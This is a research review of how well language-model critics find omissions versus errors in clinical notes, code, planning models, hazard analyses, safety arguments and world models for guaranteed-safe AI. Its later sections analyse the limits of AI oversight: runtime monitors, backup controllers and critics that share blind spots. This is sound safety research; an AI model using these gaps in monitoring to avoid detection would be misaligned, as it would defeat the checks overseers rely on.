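The version with separate calls is worse at finding errors. When it scored notes by the share of facts covered, its paired discrimination on errors was 0.66, below all eight basic critics, because an invented symptom removes no facts from the note. Anyone who adopts this version needs a second critic for errors. The single-call version does not have this problem, with paired discrimination of 0.98 on errors.

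### Why a restated fact defeats the check

Suppose a doctor's note records a tender abdomen under "Examination" and mentions it again under "Impression" as the reason for a diagnosis. If someone deletes the examination entry, the list still includes "tender abdomen" and the critic still finds it under "Impression". The critic correctly answers that the fact is present, so the procedure does not flag the deletion.

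The separate-call version flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single-call version flagged four, or 7 percent, which is about its false alarm rate. Excluding these notes would raise detection to 31 percent for separate calls and 44 percent for the single call.

The information is still in the note, so the critics are arguably right. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a doctor who reads only the examination section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, but have not tested this. Each item on the list would then include the section where the fact belongs as well as the fact itself.

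### Real notes and the reviewer's standard

The false alarm rates did not carry over to notes written by commercial products. Fox and colleagues ran both versions on 87 real notes with a verified omission and 174 that reviewers had cleared. Separate calls flagged 52 percent of the flawed notes and 22 percent of the cleared ones, while the single call flagged 85 and 44 percent. After the researchers reset its threshold on these same notes, the single call flagged 32 percent of the flawed notes and 5 percent of the cleared ones.

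Some of those false alarms may be real omissions, because whether a note counts as "clear" depends on how strict the reviewers were. The notes came from the companion study, *One note in three*, in which AI models reviewed candidate flaws in notes from three products. The reviewers were told to reject a candidate whenever they could defensibly do so, and they upheld 9.3 percent of a sample of 1,295. When only the instruction was changed, to a more lenient one, they upheld 79 percent. The wording of instructions can therefore affect the answer key used to score the critic as much as it affects the critic's own answers.

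This also makes it hard to say how common omissions are. They made up 23 percent of the flaws reported in *One note in three*, compared with 54 to 86 percent in earlier human audits. Different standards could produce a gap that large even if the notes were equally good.

### Turning requirements into rules for code

In software, the requirements can take the place of the transcript. Zhou, Towey and Chen used such a procedure at the carmaker NIO on security software for in-car WiFi (*LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, 2026).

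One Claude Opus 4.6 agent reads the requirements sentence by sentence and extracts only rules that code could be shown to violate. It records vague or contradictory text as a problem for people to resolve. Repeated runs can produce different rules even at the minimum randomness setting, so the researchers sometimes ran the agent two or three times and merged the results. A second agent then turns each rule into specific points to check, such as a minimum length or a trigger, and looks for code that enforces them.

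One requirement was that the WiFi hotspot should switch off when the system was "not in use", but it did not define that state. The first agent marked the requirement as uncertain. The second found that the code checked only some local signs of inactivity and had no connection to the state of the wider system. Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the requirement rather than the code.

The agents reported problems in 75 of 222 requirement items and reported eight possible violations in code that had already passed its tests. Developers fixed one high-priority bug as a result, and the researchers saw no false alarms among the findings they inspected. The procedure can therefore find real flaws in mature software. But the researchers did not measure recall or run a single-prompt critic on the same code, so the case provides no evidence that splitting the task raises recall on omissions.

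### Inferring what the developer assumed

A critic can also generate its questions from the code. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) uses a single prompt with five steps. The model identifies what a function does, infers what the developer must have assumed, judges whether each assumption is reasonable, works out when it would fail, and reports the resulting vulnerabilities.

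In one example, a function in the PublicCMS content management system cancels a payment after checking that the payment belongs to the current site and has the right status. The inferred belief is that a matching site is enough to authorise the cancellation. This is unreasonable because a user could cancel someone else's payment on the same site. The flaw is an omission because the function doesn't check who owns the payment.

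A reasonable belief can also be wrong. A sign-in function returned the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password, to keep attackers from learning who had an account. But it performed a slow password calculation only when the address existed, so attackers could still learn this from the response time. Of the procedures tested, only assumption inference found this flaw.

Liu and Böhme tested 50 functions with recently disclosed vulnerabilities, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. A finding counted only if it explained the known vulnerability. All the procedures below used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

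| Procedure | Known flaw reported in the vulnerable version | Same flaw reported in the fixed version | Findings per known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prompt with written reasoning | 0.54 | 0.00 | 5.2 |
| Similar prompt with the model's thinking mode | 0.68 | 0.20 | 11.3 |
| Assumption inference | 0.78 | 0.12 | 7.9 |

Thinking mode found more flaws than the expert prompt, but it also more often reported flaws that developers had already fixed. The difference between the rates of correct and false reports therefore fell from 0.54 to 0.48. With assumption inference, the difference rose to 0.66, which suggests that the critic got better at telling existing flaws from fixed ones rather than more likely to report flaws in general. However, its recall was higher than thinking mode's by only five functions.

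Removing any one step lowered recall. It fell to 0.60 without the description of what the function does, and to 0.66 when either of the two tests of a belief was removed. Adding three more agents to debate and filter the findings reduced them to 2.8 per known flaw but lowered recall to 0.36, so these agents discarded more than half of the real flaws the critic had found.

The study reports recall by type of vulnerability, which does not separate omissions from errors. The closest evidence comes from 21 flaws that no general code pattern could describe, because they depend on details such as who is allowed to do what. Assumption inference found 15 of them and thinking mode found 12.

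### Running list-then-check on a patch

A short example shows how the list would work on code. Suppose the school from earlier has three requirements for sending exam results:

- Each student receives an email with their own marks.
- No email goes out before the release date.
- If an email fails, the system tries once more and then records the failure.

A coding agent submits this patch, in which `send_email` returns `False` if delivery fails:

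```python
def email_results(students, today, release_date):
    if today < release_date:
        return
    for student in students:
        send_email(student.address, student.marks)
```

A model that has not seen the patch first splits the requirements into items that code can satisfy or violate. The critic then has to find the lines that satisfy each item:

| Item | Evidence in the patch | Verdict |
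|---|---|---|
| `email_results` sends each student their own marks | The loop passes each student's address and marks | Present |
| `email_results` sends nothing before the release date | The function returns early | Present |
| `email_results` retries a failed email once | None, because the code ignores the returned value | Absent |
| `email_results` records a second failure | None | Absent |

The critic rejects the patch and names the two missing behaviours. Without the list, it would have to notice for itself that the loop ignores a returned value. The list gives the critic candidate omissions, but it still has to decide which items are absent, whereas Guo and colleagues told their critics exactly what was missing.

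Each item names the function so that similar code elsewhere in the patch can't satisfy it. If the patch also contained a `resend_results` function with a retry, a critic checking only for "retries a failed email once" could mark the item as present because of that code, the same fault as with the tender abdomen. Quoting the relevant line for each verdict also lets a person check it, though the quoted line can still be wrong, like the faulty permission check in Yang and colleagues' example.

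### What the source never mentions

Suppose the school withholds results from students under investigation for cheating, but nobody wrote this rule into the requirements. A corrected patch could satisfy all four items and still email those students their marks. More reasoning about the list would not help, because the list comes from the requirements, which omit the rule.

The list may leave something out even when the source mentions it. Fox and colleagues tested this step on consultations they had written themselves, and the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts people had listed. But a consultation transcript contains everything the note should record, while requirements documents often omit things the program should do, as the studies of missing requirements showed.

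Inferring assumptions from the code may raise further questions that the requirements do not. In the school's patch, sending marks to everyone in `students` assumes that all of them are allowed to receive their results. The critic cannot tell whether this is true, but if it states the assumption, the school can correct it.

Liu and Böhme found the same limit in practice. Their procedure missed 11 vulnerabilities, one of which let users share files they had no permission to download. To recognise it, the critic would have needed to know that the application forbids such sharing, and general security practice does not include that rule. The procedure missed three of the 11 because it overlooked the relevant action in the code and so had no assumption to examine.

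## Missing conditions and hazards in models of the physical world

An artifact that describes a physical system has to be checked against the system itself, and a critic cannot read the facts off that system as it can from a transcript or a requirements document. The critic has to rely on general knowledge, other parts of the artifact, and records of what happened when someone acted on the artifact. Studies of planning models, hazard analyses and safety arguments give some idea of how well this works, but they offer less evidence than the studies of code.

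### Missing conditions in planning models

A planning model describes the actions a robot or other agent can take. In PDDL, the standard language for such models, each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it causes. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write PDDL from short English descriptions. This is a simplified version of its action for inflating a wheel:

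```
(:action inflate-wheel
  :parameters   (?w - wheel)
  :precondition (and (robot-holding ?w)
                     (wheel-deflated ?w)
                     (wheel-intact ?w))
  :effect       (and (wheel-inflated ?w)
                     (not (wheel-deflated ?w))))
```

The robot can inflate the wheel without a pump, although the description listed a pump among the robot's tools and the vocabulary GPT-4 created included a term for one.

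Graduate students who knew PDDL marked and corrected the flaws. The second column of figures shows the number of parameters and individual conditions in the corrected models.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and conditions | Flaws in GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Changing a tyre | 13 | 108 | 4 |

GPT-3.5 made more than 350 errors on the same task. The logistics and tyre domains come from a public planning competition, so GPT-4's training data may have included versions of them. If so, the household figure is the better guide to new domains.

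The students noted whether each flaw was an omission or an error. Among 45 of the 59 flaws, 20 were missing preconditions or effects, 23 were wrong ones, and two were syntax errors. In six of the 20 omissions, GPT-4 did not require that nothing be stacked on the object the robot was about to pick up, open, close or empty. Guan and colleagues attribute this to a shallow grasp of how actions affect each other, since the vocabulary for stacked objects was available to GPT-4.

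People found these authoring flaws, so they don't measure a critic's recall. But GPT-4 could repair an omission once someone had pointed it out. It corrected all 56 factual flaws after 59 messages of feedback in plain English. Similarly, the critics of agents' patches could act on a missing branch once they knew what it was.

### How missing conditions show up in plans

A missing precondition usually makes a planning model too permissive, like a weak postcondition in a formal specification. But some omissions make it too restrictive:

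| Flaw | Usual result | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The planner finds plans that fail in reality | Running the plan, or a person who reads it |
| Missing effect that makes a fact false | The planner finds plans that fail in reality | Running the plan, or a person who reads it |
| Missing effect that makes a fact true | The planner rejects plans that would work | A working plan that the model rejects |
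| Unnecessary precondition | The planner rejects plans that would work | A working plan that the model rejects |

GPT-4's action for removing a nut from a wheel hub wrongly required the robot to be holding the nut while the nut was still in the hub. A planner could not normally use that action, so anyone who asked for a plan to change the tyre would learn that something was wrong. With the missing pump, the planner still returns a plan, so the user gets no warning.

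Guan and colleagues suggest asking the user for a working plan whenever the planner finds none. Software can then report the first step that the model forbids. For plans that are too permissive, they rely on users to notice a bad step or on a failure during execution. They expect users to overlook some constraints until they see a finished plan.

*SPAR* (2025), a study of planning models for drones, compares a generated model with a correct one by running plans in both. Running the generated model's plans in the correct model exposes missing preconditions, and running a correct plan in the generated model exposes conditions that are too strict. Both tests need a correct model, and nobody has one for a new physical system.

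### Later benchmarks of generated models

*Text2World* (2025) tested language models on 101 planning domains, comparing each domain model they generated with a reference version. Without correction, the best performer, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 score of 57.6 out of 100 on preconditions and 58.8 on effects. After three chances to fix syntax errors, it reached 65.0 and 67.3. Much of the initial shortfall came from syntax errors, because only 72.3 percent of its first attempts were valid PDDL and invalid ones appear to score zero. If so, the valid attempts averaged about 80 on preconditions.

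The benchmark distinguishes incomplete models from models with unnecessary conditions. In a manual analysis of domains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly 10 percent of cases had both flaws, so a single label of "too weak" or "too strong" would misdescribe them.

*Text2World* also includes a small trial in which people and a language-model critic independently looked for flaws in actions that Claude had written. Their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.10), but kappa doesn't show whether the critic missed real flaws, reported false ones or did both. The trial used models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may agree with people more closely.

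A planning problem also needs a description of the starting state, and omissions from it can be just as hard to detect. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reports that small omissions of this kind were a recurring cause of failure. Some generated problems were valid PDDL, had a solution and passed a plan validator, yet did not match the reference. Not all of these were wrong, because a problem can describe the same situation in different terms. But a validator cannot distinguish a harmless difference from a missing fact.

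### Repairing a damaged model

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) ran the closest test of a critic in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*. They used 12 planning domains that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. A language model had to infer what each action was meant to do and list the changes that would repair it.

In one version of the task, the language model received only the damaged domain. In the other, it also received test plans, some of which should work and some of which should fail at a given step. If a plan that should fail runs to the end, a condition may be missing. The table includes a conventional repair program, which used the test plans but ignored the meanings of action and condition names.

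| Critic | Precision | Recall | Test plans satisfied after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program, with test plans | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, domain only | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| GLM 5.2, domain only | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, domain only | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with test plans | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

With extra reasoning, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open models from 2026, found more than four-fifths of the planted flaws, far more than GPT-4o from 2024. On the test plans, DeepSeek proposed fewer wrong repairs than GLM but also found slightly fewer of the correct ones.

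The conventional program satisfied every test plan but found only 41 percent of the real changes, because it looks for the smallest set of changes that satisfies the tests, and several sets may do so. The language models had the opposite weakness. In the Thoughtful domain, repairs from GLM 5.2 without test plans and from DeepSeek with them each satisfied only 6 percent of the tests. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend combining the two approaches, using a language model to rank candidate repairs and a conventional program to guarantee that they pass the tests.

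The main results do not separate removed conditions from added ones. If half the flaws in each domain were removals, an overall recall of 0.83 could mean a recall on omissions anywhere from 0.66 to 1.0. The domains are also public, so the language models may have memorized the originals.

High recall here is also partly due to the short list of possible changes. The prompt limited the language models to terms already in the domain, with arguments available to the action. An action with ten suitable terms has 40 possible single changes, since each term can be a positive or negative precondition or effect. Under this rule, a critic could restore a missing requirement to hold the pump if the domain had a term for pumps, but it could not point out that the domain leaves out the robot's battery if no term refers to one.

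*Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a larger omission. A language model reviewed a flawed plan for heating soup and reported that the domain had no action for switching on the microwave. The prompt included an instruction to look for missing actions but did not name the domain. The domain contained a strong clue, however, because waiting for the microwave to finish required it to be on, and no action could turn it on. A simple program could find such a gap by listing required conditions that no action produces, but no similar check would find the missing pump.

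A known working plan can instead provide the clue to what is missing. *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars* (Lutalo and Bercher) uses such a plan, with support from a language model, to repair a related type of planning model that lacks actions. The repaired model must accept the plan, which narrows the possible additions.

### Learning a condition from a failed step

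An agent may discover an unwritten condition by trying the action. In *World State Generator* (2026), a language model writes a plan as a series of states that software can check. When the simulator rejects a step, the system treats the rejection as evidence of an unstated rule and rewrites the rest of the plan. The training data included about 226,000 recorded runs in which agents failed and recovered, and the method raised success rates for two open models across seven benchmarks.

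Records of successful actions are less informative about what can go wrong. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the result of an action by consulting similar past ones. Given the action of taking a bottle of soap from a bin, the model found related successes and predicted that the agent would pick up the bottle, but nothing happened in the actual environment. The model made the same mistake with a command to connect a wire, which the environment did not recognise. These two examples were selected, so they do not show how common the failure is.

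Learning from refusals works well in a simulator, where a failed step does no harm, but it reveals only conditions that stop the action. If a robot wipes a surface with the wrong chemical and damages it, the action still succeeds, so nothing signals that the model omitted the damage.

### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers try to find such problems before the system runs. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the controllers that influence the system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains that they then ask, for each control action, whether a hazard could arise if the action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early.

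This resembles the list-then-check procedure for clinical notes. Ten control actions would produce 60 questions, ten of them about something that did not happen. But the questions come from the engineers' diagram of the system, so if the diagram leaves out a controller, there will be no questions about it.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. Including the tool in the analysis exposed hazards that, according to the paper, ordinary STPA never identifies, such as a call to the language model that nobody logs, or a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. The same questions revealed new hazards because the analysis covered a larger system. A critic that checked the answers against the original diagram would have missed them.

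Language models can evidently help with the individual steps of STPA. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy on STPA tasks, using real analyses by engineers and researchers for validation. However, a model could link every listed hazard to the correct loss even if the list lacked the most serious hazard, so accuracy on such tasks does not measure recall of hazards.

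The evidence on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component could fail and what would follow, has a similar gap. According to the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), work by Xu found that ChatGPT could identify failure modes that human analysts had missed, in case studies that included electric scooters and car seats. This shows that the analysts' lists were incomplete, but not that ChatGPT's were more complete, because a long enough list from any source will probably contain something new.

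Few published studies appear to report what share of the hazards identified by experts a language model also finds. A useful comparison would report that share, the number of invalid hazards the model proposed, and the number of new hazards that independent experts accepted. Most of this work has the language model write a new analysis. Finding omissions in an existing analysis is a different task because the critic must first recognise which hazards the analysis already covers, perhaps in different words.

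### Defeaters in safety arguments

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will operate safely in its intended environment. A defeater is a reason to doubt one of its claims. For the claim that a drone has enough charge to complete its mission, one defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. A defeater can reveal an error in the argument or an omission from it.

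Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, measured how many known defeaters a language model could produce. They used an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams (61 claims, 103 defeaters) and part of another for a drone's battery (6 claims, 20 defeaters). They gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time, with no description of the system, and asked it to list every defeater it could find. Two of the researchers then compared its lists with the known defeaters.

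In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123, or about 14 percent. Recall is therefore a little over half if only full matches count, and more than 85 percent if partial matches are included.

The recall is high for a weak, old model, but the prompt encouraged long lists and the study reports no false alarm rate or precision. Some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters about budget constraints. A later paper, *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), uses classifiers to assess whether generated defeaters are valid.

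The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed tended to challenge unstated assumptions behind a claim. In the collider case, one claim was that the controllers would trigger a beam dump only if they detected the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The experts had questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, because another signal of similar frequency could make it appear that the beam still had permission to run. GPT-3.5 did not raise this doubt. Finding other missed defeaters required knowledge of the system that was not in the prompt. Asking a critic to infer and test assumptions, as Liu and Böhme did with code, might help with the unstated assumptions, but the critic would still need that knowledge.

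The experts' list had gaps as well. When Gohar and Lutz repeatedly asked for more defeaters in the drone case, GPT-3.5 produced five that they judged feasible and that the original list of 20 lacked:

- A faulty component on board drains the battery.
- An outside emergency forces the drone to fly for longer.
- The drone misses a waypoint and has to go back.
- Repeated attempts to recover a lost GPS signal use extra power.
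- The drone has to keep dodging outside interference, such as attacks by birds.

By the researchers' own standard, the original list contained at most 20 of 25 valid defeaters, or 80 percent. One researcher wrote that list, and a larger team might have included more. The five additions show that GPT-3.5 can supply useful ideas, but the study did not count the false suggestions from this kind of search, so it doesn't show how many bad ideas an engineer would have to read to find the useful ones.

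GPT-3.5 worked from claims that someone had already made, like a critic that judges requirements one at a time. The study therefore could not test whether GPT-3.5 would notice that a necessary claim was missing.

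## What follows for world models with unmodelled phenomena

A world model can omit a phenomenon that determines whether an AI system causes harm, just as a safety argument can omit a necessary claim. To help find such gaps, proposals for proving AI systems safe already include a role for critics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticise proposed safety specifications, and Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, calls for tools that help people find hidden assumptions. Ammann co-wrote the earlier proposal and now directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. If critics mostly overlook omissions, their reviews could make a world model seem more trustworthy than it is.

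### A guarantee relative to the model

The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues has four parts:

- The policy π chooses the AI system's next action from its past observations and actions.
- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes.
- The safety specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no accident occurs.
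- The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

The real world does not appear in ψ(π, m). A separate criterion requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but the verifier cannot test this because it takes the model as given.

Suppose a fixed-wing delivery drone stalls if its airspeed falls below 20 metres per second (m/s). It measures airspeed with a tube that faces the oncoming air, and in the world model, the reading is always within 2 m/s of the true airspeed. A verifier proves that the controller never lets the reading fall below 25 m/s. The true airspeed is therefore at least 23 m/s, so the drone cannot stall.

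One winter day, ice blocks the tube and the reading sticks at 30. The controller reduces power, the true airspeed falls to 18, and the drone stalls. The proof is valid, but it relies on the statement about the sensor, which is false when ice blocks the tube, and the world model does not include ice.

Proofs about real systems have the same limit. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software but proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so such a proof does not address the other 80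 percent or so.

### The transfer argument

The case for distrusting a critic's review of a world model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Critics find omissions less often than errors.
2. The main flaws in a world model are omissions.
3. Therefore, a critic's overall recall on code overstates the share of flaws it would find in a world model.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions. Errors must make up a larger share of the flaws in the code than in the world model, and the critic's recall on each kind of flaw must be no higher for world models than for code.

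Suppose a critic has a recall of 0.85 on errors and 0.15 on omissions. These figures are only illustrative. The table applies them to two artifacts with 40 flaws each:

| | 30 errors, 10 omissions | 10 errors, 30 omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 25.5 | 8.5 |
| Omissions found | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of all flaws found | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Errors remaining | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Omissions remaining | 8.5 | 25.5 |

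The same critic finds less than half as many flaws in the second artifact, although its ability has not changed. If e is its recall on errors, o its recall on omissions and m the share of flaws that are omissions, then

overall recall = e − m(e − o).

With these recalls, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of omissions lowers overall recall by seven points. The mix matters less when the gap between recall on errors and recall on omissions is smaller. On the WordNet answer keys, GPT-5.1's recall was 86 percent for errors and 57 percent for omissions. At those rates, raising the share of omissions from 25 to 75 percent lowers overall recall only from 79 to 64 percent.

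Overall recall may still be too generous a measure for a safety proof, because one serious flaw that the critic misses can make the guarantee worthless. If a model has three serious errors and the critic finds each independently with a probability of 0.85, it finds all three 61 percent of the time. With three serious omissions and a probability of 0.15, it finds all three 0.3 percent of the time.

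### Testing the premises

Tests with flaws planted in answer keys, clinical notes and short arguments give good support to the premise that critics find omissions less often than errors. Code gives it less support. Most code benchmarks group omissions and errors in the same categories, and in MCR-Bench the critics recognised missing checks slightly more often than faulty logic.

The argument also assumes that most defects in code are errors, which is not always true. In Guo and colleagues' main set of patches written by agents, about three-quarters of the defective patches counted as omissions, although their label was broader than the one used here. Overall recall on those patches already reflects many omissions, so a mix with more omissions may not lower it much further. The argument applies better to benchmarks like CR-Bench, whose method of tracing bugs excludes many omissions.

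The premise that a world model's main flaws are omissions is plausible but largely untested. Every model leaves out most of the world, and modellers can check what they wrote more easily than what they never considered. But an omission is a flaw only if it affects the safety specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete. They do not report how many omissions and errors existing models contain. World models can also contain errors, such as wrong equations, measurements and starting conditions.

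The planning models that GPT-4 wrote had almost as many omissions as errors. This is the closest available count, but those models covered small domains with a fixed vocabulary.

Such counts may be biased towards errors, because they include only the flaws that someone found. In the illustrative artifact with 10 errors and 30 omissions, the critic would report 8.5 errors and 4.5 omissions on average. Anyone relying on those reports would wrongly conclude that errors were more common than omissions. A better test would collect accidents in systems with formal models and label each flaw by how investigators repaired the model, though it would still miss phenomena that have not yet caused an accident.

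The line between omissions and errors is also less clear in world models. The drone's model omits ice, and the labelling rule counts this as an omission because the natural repair adds an icing condition with its own rule for the sensor. But the model also states that the reading is "always" within 2 m/s of the true airspeed, and a critic that asks when this could be false might think of ice. An unmodelled phenomenon can therefore leave a questionable statement in the model, which gives a critic a better clue than a missing word in an answer key does.

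### Why recall may differ from code

Critics of world models lack some of the references that help critics of code. Someone reviewing a patch may have a written issue or a test suite, but no document lists everything that can affect an airspeed sensor. Comparing a world model with published science helps only with phenomena that scientists have described. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, among other approaches, testing a machine-learned model by checking whether it gives enough weight to specific models made by people. If those models omit the same phenomenon as the machine-learned model, the test will not reveal the omission.

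The world can also change in response to the AI system. In one example, people who are used to autonomous vehicles start driving more aggressively around them. A model based on earlier traffic would omit this behaviour, and a critic reviewing the model at the time would have no record of the behaviour to consult.

However, a physical system allows checks that a requirements document does not. A measurement that contradicts the model exposes a flaw even if nobody knows the cause, much as a missing branch can cause a visible failure when a program runs.

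Physics can also show that something is missing from a model without identifying it. Suppose a drone's model lists devices drawing 80 watts in total, but the battery is supplying 100 watts. Because energy is conserved, either the model omits 20 watts of consumption or one of the listed amounts is wrong.

Engineers also have standard lists of physical influences, such as temperature, vibration, moisture and electromagnetic interference. In a list-then-check review, a critic could ask how each one affects each sensor and motor. "Moisture" and "temperature" might well lead the critic to consider ice. But such lists work much better for machines than for human behaviour, and even a complete list would not specify the state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a perfect model of physics could not by itself determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts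 about human cells.

These differences point in both directions, so recall measured on code is not a reliable upper or lower bound for world models.

### Bounds that cover an unnamed cause

A world model can allow for some phenomena that its authors never identified, as Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. For example, a model can accurately state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. A proof that holds for every value below 50 does not depend on what causes the temperature to vary. A model that includes everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, is called a sound over-approximation.

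The drone's proof has a margin of this kind. The controller keeps the reading at 25 m/s or above and the drone stalls below 20 m/s, so the proof would still work if the model allowed a sensor error of up to 5 m/s. That would cover any error within that limit, whether from rain, wear or an insect in the tube, even if nobody had thought of its cause.

The ice caused an error of 12 m/s. To allow for that error, the controller would have to keep the reading at 32 m/s or above. If the drone cannot fly that fast, no controller can meet the requirement, and the verifier will reject them all. A wider bound therefore covers more phenomena but permits fewer useful systems.

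The bound also has to be on the right variable. Ice on the wings can raise a drone's stall speed, and allowing for a larger sensor error does not account for that. Someone still has to notice that the stall speed can vary.

Ammann's example of screening DNA shows the same trade-off. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect a person, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it also rules out some useful gene therapies. Dickson notes that a DNA sequence could also cause harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool. A conservative bound on viral entry does not cover that route, so it cannot guarantee that the sequence is harmless.

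Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest accounting for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this gives about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. But ε is hard to justify. Past flights may support an estimate for familiar conditions, but they provide little evidence about a phenomenon that has never occurred in the data. If a critic has low recall on omissions, its failure to find one is also weak support for a small ε.

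### When observations contradict the model

Another safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with observations while the system runs, and to switch to a backup controller if they don't match. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that simply switching the AI system off may be unsafe, for example in a moving car.

The drone's model might predict that reducing power will lower the airspeed reading by 3 m/s. If the reading stays at 30 m/s, a monitor can respond to the failed prediction without representing ice. It could switch to a backup controller that uses a fixed power setting and wing angle that engineers know to be safe. The backup controller should not depend on the blocked tube, or the same omission will make both controllers fail.

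Ammann describes a setup where the verifier checks only that the main controller keeps the system in a state from which the backup can recover. The check may need to cover only the next two time steps. This makes the proof easier, but the set of recoverable states also comes from a model. A drone that has lost too much height may be unrecoverable even if the model classifies its state as safe.

Monitoring also depends on what the system measures. During steady flight, the model predicts a constant airspeed, so a reading stuck at 30 raises no alarm. If the phenomenon affects something no sensor measures, such as damage from a cleaning chemical, every prediction may be correct while harm accumulates. Monitoring works best for failures that disturb the measurements early enough to leave time to act.

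One sceptic, commenting on Ammann's post, supports monitoring but argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The objection is fair against an unconditional guarantee but weaker against one that depends on a model, because the monitor checks some of the conditions under which the guarantee applies.

### Critics with the same blind spots

Using several critics is one response to low recall, and different models find partly different flaws. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 flaws, including missing functionality, in code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the flaws. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model raised this to 56.7 percent, which still left 65 flaws undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the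 strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a more able model rather than from combining different ones.

Agreement is weaker evidence when critics tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) for models that chose the better of two responses. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much statistical information as the votes of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges.

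The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same item 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Using models from different companies did not help much, since they shared errors about as often as models from the same company.

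*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These studies did not ask models to find flaws in an artifact, so their correlations may not apply to critics. However, critics of a world model have another reason to share a blind spot. If no available source describes a phenomenon, no critic has a reference for it, however different the models are.

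What agreement shows depends on what the critics agree about. If three critics report that ice could block a sensor, someone can test the claim. If all three report nothing, the result may mean that nothing is missing or that none of them noticed. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the model has a particular serious flaw, and the critics never raise false alarms. Using the illustrative recalls again, the chance that the flaw is present after a review that finds nothing is:

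| Critics that report nothing | If the flaw would be an omission | If the flaw would be an error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 46% | 13% |
| Three, with independent misses | 38% | 0.3% |
| Three, with identical misses | 46% | 13% |

Even three independent critics provide little reassurance that a model has no omissions. It would take 19 for a 95 percent chance that at least one reported a given omission. If each of the 19 also had an independent false alarm rate of 5 percent, together they would flag 62 percent of sound models. Adding critics would not help with a phenomenon that none of them had the information to recognise.

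*The End of Code Review* (2026) is more optimistic about AI reviewers. It proposes that several independent agents, possibly based on different models, must all approve a change, but it acknowledges that the models that write and review code may share blind spots. Requiring unanimous approval lets one critic stop a bad artifact, but it doesn't help when all the critics miss the same omission.

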